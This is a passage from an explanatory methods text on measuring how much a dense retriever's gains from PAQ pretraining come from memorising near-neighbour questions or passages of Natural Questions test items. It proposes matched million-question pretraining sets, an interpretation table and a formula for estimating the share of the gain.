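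About a third of NQ's test questions have a paraphrase in NQ's own training set, so fine-tuning on that set could restore what the deletion removed from PAQ. The simplest solution is to also delete those paraphrases from the fine-tuning data of every retriever in the experiment.

### Making a million questions enough

Repeating the pretraining on all of PAQ several times would take a lot of computation. Oğuz and colleagues improved their NQ score by pretraining on a random sample of 1 million questions, which takes about a sixty-fifth of the computation for the same number of passes.

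Their result with a random sample of a million PAQ questions is already a crude removal experiment. The sample should contain only about five of the roughly 325 exact copies, and a test question with ten paraphrases in PAQ has only a 14% chance of having even one of them in the sample. Remembered questions, like remembered passages, can therefore explain only part of the improvement, unless the improvement was very small. For the same reason, deleting near neighbours from the sample would change almost nothing.

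The researcher should instead put the near neighbours in deliberately. Suppose PAQ has 60,000 of them. The experiment could then use three pretraining sets of a million questions each. All three would share the same 940,000 random questions, none of them about passages that answer test questions, and differ only in the other 60,000:

| Pretraining set | The other 60,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Questions kept | The near neighbours of the test questions |
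| Questions removed | Different questions about the same passages |
| Passages removed | Random questions about other passages |

Replacing questions controls for the size of the sets, as a random deletion would, by keeping them all the same size. In the third set, the passages that answer test questions must not be used as wrong answers in pretraining either, or the retriever would learn to rank them low. The comparison also includes a baseline without pretraining.

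Near neighbours would make up 6% of the first set, compared with less than 0.1% of PAQ, so this design should exaggerate the effect of memorisation. Fröbe and colleagues found that the benefit of leakage shrank as they added more unrelated training data. A clear null result would therefore be strong evidence that near neighbours don't matter in the full PAQ either. A positive result would show that near neighbours can matter, but not that they do in the full PAQ.

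### What each result would mean

| Recall@20 on test questions with near neighbours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three sets beat the baseline equally | The improvement doesn't depend on particular questions or passages |
| Only "questions kept" does better than the other two | The retriever remembered questions |
| Only "passages removed" does worse than the other two | The retriever remembered passages |
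| The score falls with each removal | It remembered both |
| No set beats the baseline | The million questions were too few to reproduce the gain, so the experiment says nothing about memory |

The first result would not rule out shallow generalisation, since all three sets still show the retriever what NQ questions look like. Testing the same retrievers on MS MARCO would help check for this and would need no further pretraining.

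Test questions without near neighbours or familiar passages serve as a check. The retriever should score the same on them whichever of the three sets it was trained on. If it also does worse on these questions when the near neighbours are removed, those neighbours were better training data in general, perhaps because they were more natural or covered more popular subjects.

The share of the gain that depends on near neighbours and their passages is

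$$\frac{R_{\text{kept}} - R_{\text{removed}}}{R_{\text{kept}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each $R$ is a Recall@20 and "removed" refers to the third set. If the baseline scored 78.4%, the first set 80.4% and the third 79.9%, the share would be 25%.

Chance differences between training runs limit the precision of this measurement. If two runs disagreed on 8% of the test questions, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Five runs per set would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points, so the share in the example could be from about 5% to 45%. That is precise enough to rule out memory as the main explanation, but not to distinguish a small contribution from none.

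Fifteen pretraining runs of a million questions each would still take less than a quarter of the compute of one run on the full PAQ. Testing takes a larger share of the compute than usual, because each retriever has to encode all 21 million passages again. A pilot study could avoid this as Oğuz and colleagues did during development, by searching a smaller collection of up to 300,000 passages, including difficult wrong ones for each question. They found that the results tracked the full evaluation well.

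### Randomising within one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a study that compared several levels of exposure to benchmark questions in one training run of a language model. The training data contained some questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and excluded another 10,000 as a control.

For PAQ, the researcher could randomly divide the test questions into three groups and treat each group differently within the same pretraining set. The researcher would keep the first group's near neighbours, remove the second group's near neighbours but keep its passages, and remove both for the third. Rotating the treatments over three runs would test every question under every condition. An unusually good or bad run would then affect all three treatments alike.

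Test questions that share a neighbour or a passage would have to stay in the same group, since otherwise a pretraining question kept for one test question could help another. Training on one film's cast may also improve retrieval for other films, so some help would still cross between groups. The comparison therefore measures memory of particular questions and passages, but not familiarity with a subject.

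The order of training matters too. In the language model study, the effect of benchmark questions inserted early could fade as training continued. A retriever trained on a small PAQ set would see at most a million other questions before returning to each near neighbour. On the full set it might see 65 million, which would give it more time to forget. If the small experiment finds an effect, the next step is to pretrain twice on nearly all of PAQ, once with the near neighbours removed and once with the same number of random questions removed.
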